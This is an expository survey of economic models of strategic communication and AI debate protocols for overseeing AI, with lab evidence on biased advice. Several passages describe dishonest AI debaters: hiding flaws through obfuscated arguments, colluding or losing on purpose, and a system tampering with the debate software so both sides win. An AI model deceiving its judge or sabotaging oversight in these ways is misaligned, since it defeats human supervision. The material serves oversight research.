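Cheap talk conveys nothing once the bias $b$ reaches 1/4, and a lying cost raises that limit to $k + 1/4$. With $k = 1/4$, a head who wants $500,000 more than he needs asks for $1 million no matter how much he needs.

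Kartik points out that a chance of meeting a gullible director can work like a lying cost, because a head who exaggerates wildly might get far more than he wants. That wouldn't restrain a debater who only wants the verdict A, since a gullible judge would give that verdict.

### Two debaters who pay for their lies

*Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two opposed senders who both know the state and a receiver who chooses between two actions. Suppose a board should buy a firm if it is worth more than its price. One debater always wants the purchase and the other never does. Each privately tells the board how far the firm's value is above or below the price. A debater who gives a false figure suffers a loss proportional to the error, and the loss from a $100 million error equals the gain from winning.

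In one equilibrium, the board always decides correctly. The debater against buying is always honest. The debater for buying claims a surplus of $100 million whenever the true surplus is between zero and $100 million, and is otherwise honest. The board buys only if that debater claims at least $100 million, because if the firm were overpriced, such a claim would cost the debater more than winning is worth.

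But suppose the surplus is $30 million and both debaters say so. The board has to refuse to buy, since otherwise the debater for buying could avoid the cost of exaggerating. So the board must conclude that the firm is probably overpriced even though the debater who opposes the purchase has just admitted that it is underpriced. Vaccari shows that every equilibrium in which the board is always right needs beliefs of this kind. All of these equilibria are ruled out if the board may not assume that both debaters have departed from their strategies when a departure by one would explain what it hears.

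In the equilibrium that does survive, the debaters randomise. With a true surplus of $25 million, each is honest half the time. Otherwise the debater for buying claims a surplus between $25 million and $75 million, and its opponent claims a shortfall in the same range. When they disagree about whether to buy, the board sides with the larger figure. The opponent lies half the time, and it then wins whenever the other debater is honest and half the time when the other exaggerates. So the board makes the wrong decision in

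$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 37.5\%$$

of such cases. The figure is 18% when the surplus is $40 million, and once the firm is worth at least $50 million more or less than its price, both debaters are honest and the board is always right. If all the closer cases are equally likely, it gets a third of them wrong.

Both debaters have to be unpredictable. If one were predictable, its opponent would either outbid it at little cost or give up and avoid the cost of trying. On average, the debater on the wrong side gains nothing by lying, because its extra wins only just offset the cost of its lies.

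With only the debater for buying, the board would make more mistakes in close cases. In the equilibrium that Vaccari finds most plausible for one sender, the debater would claim a surplus of $50 million in every such case, and the board would always buy. It would be wrong half the time, compared with a third when there is an opponent. Without lying costs, the two debaters couldn't have improved the board's decisions.

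The board can treat the two figures equally only because the debaters are equally matched. If lying costs one debater less, the board should demand more from that debater. Raising one debater's cost of lying also leads the other to reveal more. But if silence costs nothing, there is again a plausible equilibrium without errors. In it, the board relies on one debater and ignores the other, who therefore says nothing.

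### What a lie could cost an AI debater

The organisers of a debate could check some claims afterwards and penalise lies. Suppose a lie raises a debater's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, and the organisers check one claim in 20. If they recognise every falsehood they check, the penalty has to exceed the value of eight wins to make the lie unprofitable. If they recognise only half, it has to exceed the value of 16. The lies that are hardest to detect therefore carry the smallest expected penalty, and those are the ones a weak judge most needs protection from. In Kartik's model, the cost of lying also depends on a claim's literal meaning, so a true but misleading claim incurs none.

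Training might instead make a model reluctant to lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* gives some reason to doubt that this reluctance is strong. When models could choose which position to defend before a judge who disagreed with them, they tended to choose the judge's position over their own. They may have been deferring to the judge more than calculating how to win, but either way they showed little reluctance to argue against their own beliefs.

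Hasani Balyani and colleagues observed something closer to Kartik's exaggeration. Their models typically reported the state plus their own bias, and a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it. But a model that simply named its highest-payoff action would produce the same figures, so they aren't clear evidence of a lying cost. And if reluctance to lie comes from training, further training that rewards only winning could remove it.

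### Choosing a test before knowing the answer

The second assumption is that the sender commits to a reporting rule. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender decides, before learning the state, how likely each message will be in each state, and can't depart from this rule afterwards. The receiver knows the rule and sees the message. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report its full result to a judge. The paper's numbers also apply to the judge who thinks A is 70% likely.

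Suppose a consultant for B commits to a test. Out of 100 questions, the test reports "B" on all 30 where B is correct and on 30 of the 70 where A is correct. It reports "A" on the other 40. A judge who hears "B" gives B a 50% chance of being correct. If she breaks ties in the consultant's favour, B wins 60 verdicts although it is correct only 30 times.

The consultant can't get a verdict for B more than 60% of the time with any other rule, because the judge's belief in B must average 30% across all reports and must be at least 50% for each verdict for B. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that no other form of communication would serve the sender better than the best rule it can commit to in advance.

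The judge reaches 70 correct verdicts, 40 for A and 30 for B, the same total as without the consultant. Her accuracy doesn't improve even though her uncertainty falls by 0.281 bits, more than in any of the three invented debates compared earlier. The consultant gives her just enough information to change some of her verdicts, but the new verdicts are right no more often than the old ones would have been.

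### When competition brings everything out

A debater for A can ruin this test by committing to a second one, which proves B in one of every 50 questions where B is correct and otherwise gives no result. B is correct in 30 of the 60 questions where the first test's result is "B". The second test proves B in 0.6 of those 30 on average, which leaves 29.4 unproven questions where B is correct and 30 where A is correct. The judge therefore picks A whenever she sees no proof, and B's share of the verdicts drops from 60% to 0.6%.

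The debater for B would have done better to reveal the answer every time and win 30% of the time. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* shows that the same holds generally. Each sender can guarantee itself the full-revelation payoff by revealing everything, and since one's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than that in equilibrium. If both tests left some doubt, one of the senders could exploit it with a sufficiently extreme test. With two possible states, every equilibrium is therefore fully revealing, unless the senders don't care what the judge learns. With more states and a finite number of actions, the judge generally learns enough to choose the best action.

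Competition can reduce how much information is revealed when each sender controls only part of it. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two drug firms, each of which can publish trials of its own drug only. Each drug works well for one customer in five. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy the better one only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well for them. If neither firm publishes, each sells to 25% of customers. If one publishes, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. If both publish, each gets 34%. Each firm therefore sells more by not publishing, whatever the other does, whereas a cartel would publish both sets of trials.

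If each firm could also test its rival's drug, full revelation would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica call an environment *Blackwell-connected* if, whatever the other senders do, each sender can produce alone any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. They prove that competition never leaves the receiver with less information than collusion would, whatever the senders want, if and only if the environment is Blackwell-connected. The result covers only equilibria in which the senders don't randomise over tests. Debaters may meet this condition if each can investigate both answers, but may not if each holds evidence only about their own answer.

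An ordinary debate differs from these models in other ways. The senders choose their tests at the same time, but debaters usually take turns. Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that when senders take turns, one may withhold information for fear of what disclosing it would lead others to reveal. The senders in their model also have no private information when they choose. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* lets senders have some private information, but they can't be certain of the answer. The receiver processes everything without effort, so nobody can hide a good test among useless messages, as a debater facing a weak judge might.

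### Interests that average out

A user can also benefit from competition between AIs that aren't strict opponents. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several AI models, each made by a different drug company. Each model's payoff is higher if the patient does well, but also if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. One company's extra sale is another's loss, so averaging the models' payoffs cancels out the sales and leaves only the benefit to the patient.

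More precisely, the user's payoff $u$ must lie within $\varepsilon$ of some mixture of the AIs' payoffs $U_i$, for every action $a$ and state $y$:

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The weights $w_i$ can't be negative, and $c$ is a constant. Each company commits to a rule for how its model will converse, and the user knows these rules. If a single honest AI could tell her which action is best, then in every equilibrium she does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI.

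To prove this, first take $\varepsilon = 0$ and suppose the doctor did worse than that in some equilibrium. If one company switched to an honest model, she would make the best choice, whichever company it was. Her payoff would rise, and so would the weighted average of the companies' payoffs, because it differs from hers only by a constant. At least one company would therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the equilibrium. When the match is imperfect, the average can be off by $\varepsilon$ both before and after the switch, which gives the $2\varepsilon$.

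This theorem gives no useful guarantee for debaters who care only about winning. One gets 1 for a verdict of A and the other gets 1 for a verdict of B, so no mixture of their payoffs depends on which answer is correct. The closest mixture misses the judge's payoff by 1/2, which guarantees only that she loses at most 1, and that holds even if she is wrong every time. Full revelation can still follow from the zero-sum result if its conditions hold. Now suppose each debater also gets a bonus, however small, when the verdict is correct. When we add the debaters' payoffs, the payoffs from winning total 1 whatever the verdict, so only the bonuses vary. Since the theorem also holds for weights that don't add up to 1, we can scale the bonuses up until they match the judge's payoff exactly, which makes $\varepsilon$ zero. However, somebody has to know the correct answers to award the bonus, at least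 on the training questions.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether misaligned interests average out. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the human, and under 100 rephrasings of it, which stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best mixture of the 100 came substantially closer to the "human" ratings than the best single one. However, rephrasing a prompt produces fairly random errors, which tend to cancel out in a mixture. If every company wanted its customers to spend more time with its product, no mixture would remove that bias.

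### Does training commit a debater?

All these results on competition assume that the senders fix their rules in advance and that the receiver knows them. Researchers disagree about whether this holds for trained models. Collina and colleagues say that a company commits to a rule when it deploys a model with fixed weights, and that users learn the rule from the model's past responses. Hasani Balyani and colleagues think cheap talk describes a model better, because a model speaks after seeing the case and can't commit to a policy that outsiders have verified.

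*Information Bargaining* (2025) divides commitment into three steps: the sender chooses a rule, tells the receiver what it is, and then follows it. Training sets the rule for an AI debater, and a model with fixed weights follows it even though it argues after seeing the case, so the first and third steps are met. The second is missing, because a judge can't tell from the weights how often the debater for B will argue for B when A is correct. As *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) points out, the receiver in the standard persuasion model has nothing to estimate because she knows the rule. A judge of AI debaters would have to infer it from their record.

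In the earlier example, conceding 40 questions out of 100 benefits the consultant for B only because the judge would otherwise stop believing it. If developers trained the consultant against a judge whose responses never changed, reporting "B" on one of those 40 questions would win the verdict. Training would reinforce such reports, and the concessions would gradually disappear. The trained model would then behave just like a cheap-talk sender, even though its weights are fixed. The concessions would survive only if the judge noticed the consultant becoming less honest and trusted it less.

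A model may also behave differently in use than it did in testing. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies this sort of partial commitment, with a central bank that sometimes follows its official reporting rule and sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader wants. In our example, the judge will pick B after a report of "B" only if at most 30 of the 70 questions on which A is correct produce that report. Suppose the consultant follows its rule with probability $x$ and otherwise always reports "B". Even an honest rule then produces $70(1-x)$ false reports, which is more than 30 if $x$ is below 4/7 (about 57%). Below that threshold, the consultant can't persuade her to pick B, whatever its rule.

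Other arrangements can sometimes replace commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender discloses both the experiment it ran and the result, and the receiver responds to any unexpected disclosure with an action that the sender dislikes. This makes the persuasion outcome an equilibrium. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), the parties can commit to payments but the sender can say anything, and the sender can still do as well as in a corresponding persuasion model. An enforceable penalty for false reports could therefore partly replace a fixed reporting rule. But replacing a lone sender's commitment won't necessarily help the judge, since the consultant for B left her accuracy at 70% even with full commitment.

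## Theory: debates in which the judge checks one step

When nobody can check anything and both debaters know the answer, the debater for A wins equally often whether A is right or wrong. One reliable check at the end of the debate is enough to change this.

Suppose Alice argues for A with a list of steps, and A follows if every step is true. Bob argues against A and picks one step for the judge to check. Alice wins unless that step turns out to be false. If A is right and she has a sound argument for it, she wins whatever Bob picks. If A is wrong, at least one of her steps is false, and Bob picks a false one with some probability $c$. So

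$$P(\text{Alice wins} \mid \text{A is right}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{Alice wins} \mid \text{A is wrong}) = 1 - c.$$

A judge who starts at 70% for A is now right with probability $0.7 + 0.3c$, which is 77.5% if $c$ is 1/4. This probability rises to 98.3% if the debaters repeat the debate ten times, with a fresh pick each time, and she rejects A after any failed check.

The judge checks only one step, but Bob could have picked any of them, so none of Alice's steps is cheap talk any more. Lipman's court works similarly, with a document in place of the check, but here Alice's argument can be far too long for the judge to read. Most of the research on such debates comes from computer science.

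### Recursive debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice says there are 170. She must divide her total between the numbers below 500, which include 95 primes, and the rest, which include 73. Her two figures have to add up to 170, so at least one is wrong. If she says 95 and 75, Bob points to the 75. She then divides the 75 between the numbers from 500 to 749 and those from 750 to 999, and Bob again points to a half with a wrong figure.

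After at most ten rounds, only one number is left, and Alice's figure for it is wrong. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime and check that Alice's figures add up. If Alice had said 168, she could have given the true figure for every half, and Bob would have had nothing to attack. Doubling the range adds one round, so counting the primes below a trillion takes 40 rounds.

The same method works for a long calculation. Alice states the result at the end and halfway through, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

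A judge with limited time can solve some problems alone and can check a proposed solution to others. Each extra turn in such a debate brings harder problems within reach. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in the class PSPACE there is a fast judging procedure under which optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns.

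Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it rests on the strong assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. The theorem also doesn't show that training would produce debaters who play optimally. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on debate should put learning at its centre, though it describes it as tempting to conclude from the theorem that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems.

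Randomness causes another difficulty. If each step of a simulation is partly random, a dishonest Alice can choose the outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob then cannot point to any single step as wrong. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

The debate theorem helps explain why a second debater is useful. A well-known result shows that a single untrusted party can convince a fast checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that the proof of this result needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. That proof fails if some steps require asking a person for a judgement, because nobody can write down how the person arrives at it. The debate theorem still holds in that case.

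### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which of Alice's figures is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often keep an opponent from knowing where the error is. In their tests, in which people debated physics questions, a debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where.

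They use RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two very large primes, to explain the problem. Suppose Alice says that it has no factors other than 1 and itself. A quick test shows Bob that she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is so hard that codes rely on the difficulty. Alice divides her claim in two: there is no factor below some number X, and none above it. Bob knows that one of these is false, but he can't tell which. If he guesses one, she divides that range again.

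Suppose the argument grows to a million steps, one of which is false. If Bob can only pick a step at random, $c$ is one in a million and the judge's accuracy rises from 70% to 70.00003%, so for practical purposes the debate is cheap talk again.

The judge can't simply believe Bob when he says that Alice's argument must contain a mistake, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long and correct proof. If the judge checked steps at random, she would have to check a great many to tell an honest argument from a dishonest one, since every step of the honest argument is true and almost every step of the dishonest one is too.

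Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate, because Bob might convince the judge that factors are hard to find and that his failure to find one therefore means little. They had no such remedy for the physics questions, where honest arguments looked much the same as dishonest ones. They wrote out two honest arguments less than halfway, and each already contained about 30 claims. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to side with the honest debater on it.

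In their recipe for a dishonest argument, the debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats this many times. The debater ends up either defending something true or having a set of useful false claims that its opponent has not managed to refute.

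The economic models usually assume that a sender who knows the state also knows what evidence would reveal it. Here both debaters know that Alice is wrong, but Bob doesn't know which step would prove it. Milgrom and Roberts's argument for competition therefore fails here, because it needs somebody who prefers the right decision and can prove the truth. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater can verify.

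### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by having Alice write out every step in a form that a person could check. Bob reads all the steps, predicts what a person would say about each, and points to one he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the argument contains a mistake, Bob can find it just by working through the steps.

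One example is a long legal contract, in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions. Checking every passage would take an expert far too long. In the debate, the number of passages that people have to judge doesn't grow with the length of the contract. The honest debater needs little more computing power than the task itself would take, and it can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because both the judge and the honest debater have a manageable amount of work.

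The protocol also handles steps that involve chance. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and she excludes a study because of a serious flaw. Experts might disagree about the flaw, so she states the probability that a person would see one, say 75%. She and Bob then each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part of the sum. If the result is 0.75 or less, the study counts as flawed. The outcome is random as long as either of them chooses at random, so Alice can't pick convenient outcomes as she could in the simulation. If Bob disputes the 75%, the judge puts the question to human raters and compares their answers with Alice's figure.

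The number of raters needed depends on how much errors in the probabilities can change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number $K$. With $K = 1$, an error of one percentage point in every probability changes the probability of the final conclusion by at most one point. The number of answers needed grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument, though it can still be very large. With the constants in their published protocol and $K = 1$, the judge has to measure a probability to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. Proofs like this often use larger constants than necessary, so fewer answers may be enough.

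If the judge's answers are certain rather than random, she has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits she needs, where a bit is a single yes or no. Suppose a circuit with a million logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the name, which takes 20 bits, and then reads what Alice wrote for that gate and for its two inputs. That makes 23 bits in all. For a circuit with $s$ gates, the number is at most

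$$\log_2 s + 3.$$

The judge can't do much better. If she reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on those before it, there are at most $2^{\ell}$ places in the input and the transcript where she might look. So if the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, she has to read at least 20 bits.

For an input of a million bits, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, a figure the paper presents as holding regardless of how complex the problem is. By the paper's own upper bound, the judge would read 43 bits if the judging procedure needs a circuit of $n^2$ gates for $n$ input bits, and 63 if it needs $n^3$ gates, which are still very small numbers. However, the measure counts every bit equally, even one that would take an expert a whole afternoon to determine. The result also covers all of PSPACE only if the debaters have unlimited computing power, so flaws that nobody can find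 remain a problem.

Writing out the whole argument can be impossible. An AI may reach a conclusion by a short route that people can't follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can check may be too long for any AI to produce. The debaters then have to explore a small part of the argument without ever writing down the rest, which brings back the problem of recursive debate.

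### Saying how likely each part is to be wrong

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, returns to recursion but gives Bob an easier job, since he doesn't have to say which part of a claim is false. In the corrected version, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false parts is. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. In each round, Bob's probability for a claim is compared with what his probabilities for its parts imply. In the last round, his probability is compared with the judge's own answer. Alice gains the size of his error if she named its direction correctly and loses the same amount if she didn't.

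Suppose Alice makes a false claim and divides it into ten parts. One part is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one part is false and that all ten are equally likely to be false, so he gives each part a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim a 0% chance. If Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points one time out of ten. On average she gains nothing, so hiding the flaw no longer helps her.

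But a dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. Say the claim has 100 parts, all true and all necessary. Bob says that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He concludes that the claim is certainly false, yet his probability for each part is off by only one percentage point, so Alice has very little to gain by challenging any single part.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. Suppose the answer to each part changes with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and however the changes are linked to each other,

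$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

In the example with 100 necessary parts, $\rho$ is 100. A conclusion drawn from many independent studies can have a much smaller $\rho$, because a few bad studies won't overturn it. The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so that when Bob's false probabilities are compared with the judge's answer, an honest Alice wins back more than she lost in earlier rounds.

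The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, using the probability of each part given the others, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as authors.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. Alice may therefore lose when she is right, but a dishonest Alice doesn't gain from making her argument unstable. Long mathematical proofs are unstable because a single wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use this protocol for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

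The guarantee is weaker than those of the earlier protocols in two ways. It applies on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. It also depends on a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds the best reply to it. For every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who beats her, but there may be no single Bob who beats all of them. The proof constructs a Bob for each dishonest Alice by a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows only that a suitable Bob exists and isn't much larger than Alice, and training still has to find him.

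The bound on Bob's size grows very quickly with the number of parts in each round. With $q$ parts, it includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable arguments. Alice again divides her claim into parts, but now she says which of them are true. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case she loses at once if he is right. Otherwise he picks a part at random, by a rule described below, and the debate continues with that part until the judge can check what is left.

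Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If she is wrong about the claim, at most half of the papers support it, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all papers. Bob picks at random from the two thirds that she listed as supporting her. The chance that he picks one she lied about is at least

$$\frac{2/3 - 1/2}{2/3} = \frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

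He doesn't need to know which papers those are, so it makes no difference how well she has hidden them.

Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support her. A single lie among the 50 could give her a false majority. A random pick would catch it only 2% of the time, and Bob might have to check all 50 papers to be sure. He can reject this kind of argument as too sensitive.

To measure sensitivity in general, Li and colleagues give each part $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more. They choose the weights so that every set of parts whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the *fractional block sensitivity*,

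$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every such set } S.$$

Bob then picks part $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, the parts she lied about form one of these sets, so he picks a lie with probability at least $1/\rho$.

If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her, her conclusion is false only if at least 17 of those reports are lies. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, and $\rho$ is about 3.9. If she says 50, each paper gets a weight of 1 and $\rho$ is 50. With a limit of $\rho = 4$, the fewest supporting papers she can claim is 66. But if 60 papers really support her, she is right and still can't win with this argument, because its $\rho$ is about 5.5. She has to find a less sensitive argument.

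Each part may need dividing again. Whether a paper is sound, for example, may depend on its data and methods. With $d$ levels of division, Bob has to pick a lie $d$ times in a row, and his chance of doing so is at least $\rho^{-d}$. If the debaters repeat the debate on the order of

$$\rho^d \log n$$

times, where $n$ is the length of the question, they will almost certainly expose a false answer. The table shows what this means when $\rho$ is 4 and each claim has 99 parts.

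| Levels | Chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 99% chance | Steps in the full argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 17 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 72 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 293 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,714 | 9.5 billion |

The judge checks at most one step per debate, so five levels require at most 4,714 checks. That is a lot for one question, but a tiny fraction of the 9.5 billion steps in the full argument.

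In this protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. If Alice is right and has an argument below the limit, she wins every debate by telling the truth. If she is wrong, Bob can expose any lie by following the same random rule over enough repetitions, so he no longer has to adapt to her strategy. The guarantee holds for each individual question, not just on average.

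Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for answers. Suppose that every division in the argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and that all the final questions are different. Anyone who wants to be right with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, whether the claim is true or false, then needs at least

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\rho^d$$

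answers. With five levels, $\rho = 4$ and an error rate of 1%, that is about 1,004. The bound counts the answers that Bob works out for himself as well as the ones that the judge gives. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks a single step but Bob has to look through all of them.

To beat this bound, a protocol would have to use something other than answers to questions. In mathematics, a checker can exploit the exact form of a computation. Li and colleagues doubt that this would work for human judgement, because the checker would essentially have to read the code that produces the judgement.

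### When the final check is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the judge getting the last check right. If she gets one check in 100 wrong at random in the five-level case, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of 4,714 debates and a dishonest one about 52. That difference is smaller than the expected chance variation. The judge could no longer reject a claim after one failed check, and she would need about 245,000 debates to tell the two cases apart with 99% reliability.

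Running more debates can compensate for a judge's random mistakes but not for her systematic ones. If she always accepts a certain kind of false step, Alice can put her lies in steps of that kind. If she always rejects a certain kind of true step, a dishonest Bob can steer every debate towards one. In an argument with 9.5 billion steps, an error rate of 1% gives him 95 million such steps to choose from. A judge with a low average error rate may therefore do badly, because the debaters decide which step she sees.

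Irving and colleagues worry especially about people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe. They suggest using a majority vote of several judges, or training people to judge better. A vote helps if the judges make different mistakes, but not if they share a bias. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023 whether debate can still work when the judge answers some questions wrongly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees that account for such errors, for a setting in which a person questions a single AI. Applying these guarantees requires specifying how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

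### Questions that don't divide, and debaters who don't compete

The protocols also need questions that can be divided into parts a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano doubt that much expert knowledge can be divided this way. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something because of long experience, without being able to write down an argument that would make a layperson equally sure. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge checking one step of a proof in mathematics she has never studied. She might be able to see that a statement follows from three others without knowing what the words mean, but Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this.

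Bob also has to want to win. If both debaters preferred the judge to accept a false claim, Bob could point to a true step and lose on purpose. Zero-sum rewards discourage this, even over many debates, but only if the debaters care about the rewards. Irving and colleagues also mention that a very capable system could tamper with the debate's software so that both sides win every time.

Chen, Kalai and Xi remove the opponent. They consider conclusions that would stay the same if a small fraction, say 1%, of the human answers behind them changed. If such a conclusion is false, more than 1% of the answers that the AI reports must be wrong, and 459 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. The AI must also prove cryptographically that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. With no second debater, the AI has nobody to collude with. But the method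 needs an exact description of the whole computation at the start, whereas debaters can decide how to divide a question as they go.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the judge reaches the right verdict, the debaters remain free to choose what else the judge learns.

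## Experiments: biased advice from people and from language models

The theory assumes that senders and receivers find their best strategies and expect each other to do the same. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories since the 1990s and have found fairly consistently that biased advisers reveal more of the truth than any equilibrium allows, and that their listeners believe too much of what they hear. Language models in the adviser's role also reveal too much.

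### People advising people

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) had 92 people, most of them UCLA undergraduates, play a small version of the budget game. A computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number to the sender, who then told the receiver a number. The receiver chose any whole number from 1 to 9. She earned most by matching the true number, while the sender earned most if her choice exceeded the true number by a known amount, the bias. No two people played together more than once, and everyone saw the true number at the end of each round.

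The table shows the correlations in the experiment, with the predictions of the most informative equilibrium in brackets.

| Bias | What the sender should reveal | True number and message | Message and choice | True number and choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The number | 0.92 (1) | 0.97 (1) | 0.88 (1) |
| 1.2 | Whether it is above 3 | 0.90 (0.75) | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.83 (0.87) |
| 2 | Whether it is above 1 | 0.73 (0.50) | 0.79 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.71) |
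| 4 | Nothing | 0.39 (0) | 0.54 (0) | 0.21 (0) |

The theory correctly predicts the main pattern, which is that less information gets through as the bias grows. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) report that 25 years of experiments show this pattern but give little to no support for the strategies the theory predicts.

With a bias of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, and a receiver should choose 5 whatever she hears. In the experiment, however, the messages carried information. Senders said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds, so a lower message usually meant that the true number was low. Receivers allowed for exaggeration, but not enough. When the message was "5", the true number averaged 3.25, while receivers chose 4.3 on average.

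This trust lowered the receivers' earnings. They earned 65.8 points a round, while a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could expect 71.6. The frequencies that Cai and Wang report imply that a receiver who knew how often each message went with each number would have earned about 77, so the advice was useful to someone who could interpret it correctly.

Receivers didn't do better with practice. In one session, 32 people played 31 rounds with a bias of 4. The receivers averaged 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six.

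### Why people are too honest

Cai and Wang tested whether receivers simply defer to experts by giving senders a random number instead of the true one 10% of the time, which made them less expert. This had no noticeable effect. They prefer an explanation based on how many steps ahead people think. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe them. A slightly more sophisticated sender expects to be believed and names the number he wants the receiver to choose. A slightly more sophisticated receiver expects this and subtracts the bias. Equilibrium would require everyone to carry this reasoning through to the end. About 75% of the subjects fitted one of the types in this scheme.

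Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, compared this explanation with the simpler one that people dislike lying. In their main game, a sender sees whether a colour is blue or green. The receiver can take a safe option that pays both of them 50 points, or bet on a colour. If the receiver correctly bets on blue, both get 80. If she correctly bets on green, she gets 80 and the sender gets only 10. In equilibrium the sender reveals nothing and the receiver takes the safe option, but senders in the experiment revealed some information.

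To find out why, Lafky and colleagues put players in teams of two and had teammates exchange opinions on how to play, which showed what they expected of their opponents. The great majority of senders did what was best for themselves given those expectations, though the expectations were often wrong. The same people also reported private information in a task without a receiver, and their honesty there was a poor predictor of their honesty in the game. Knowing whether a round counted towards the other side's pay made no difference either. Much of the apparent preference for honesty therefore seems to come from senders' guesses about the receiver, and it could disappear if they guessed better.

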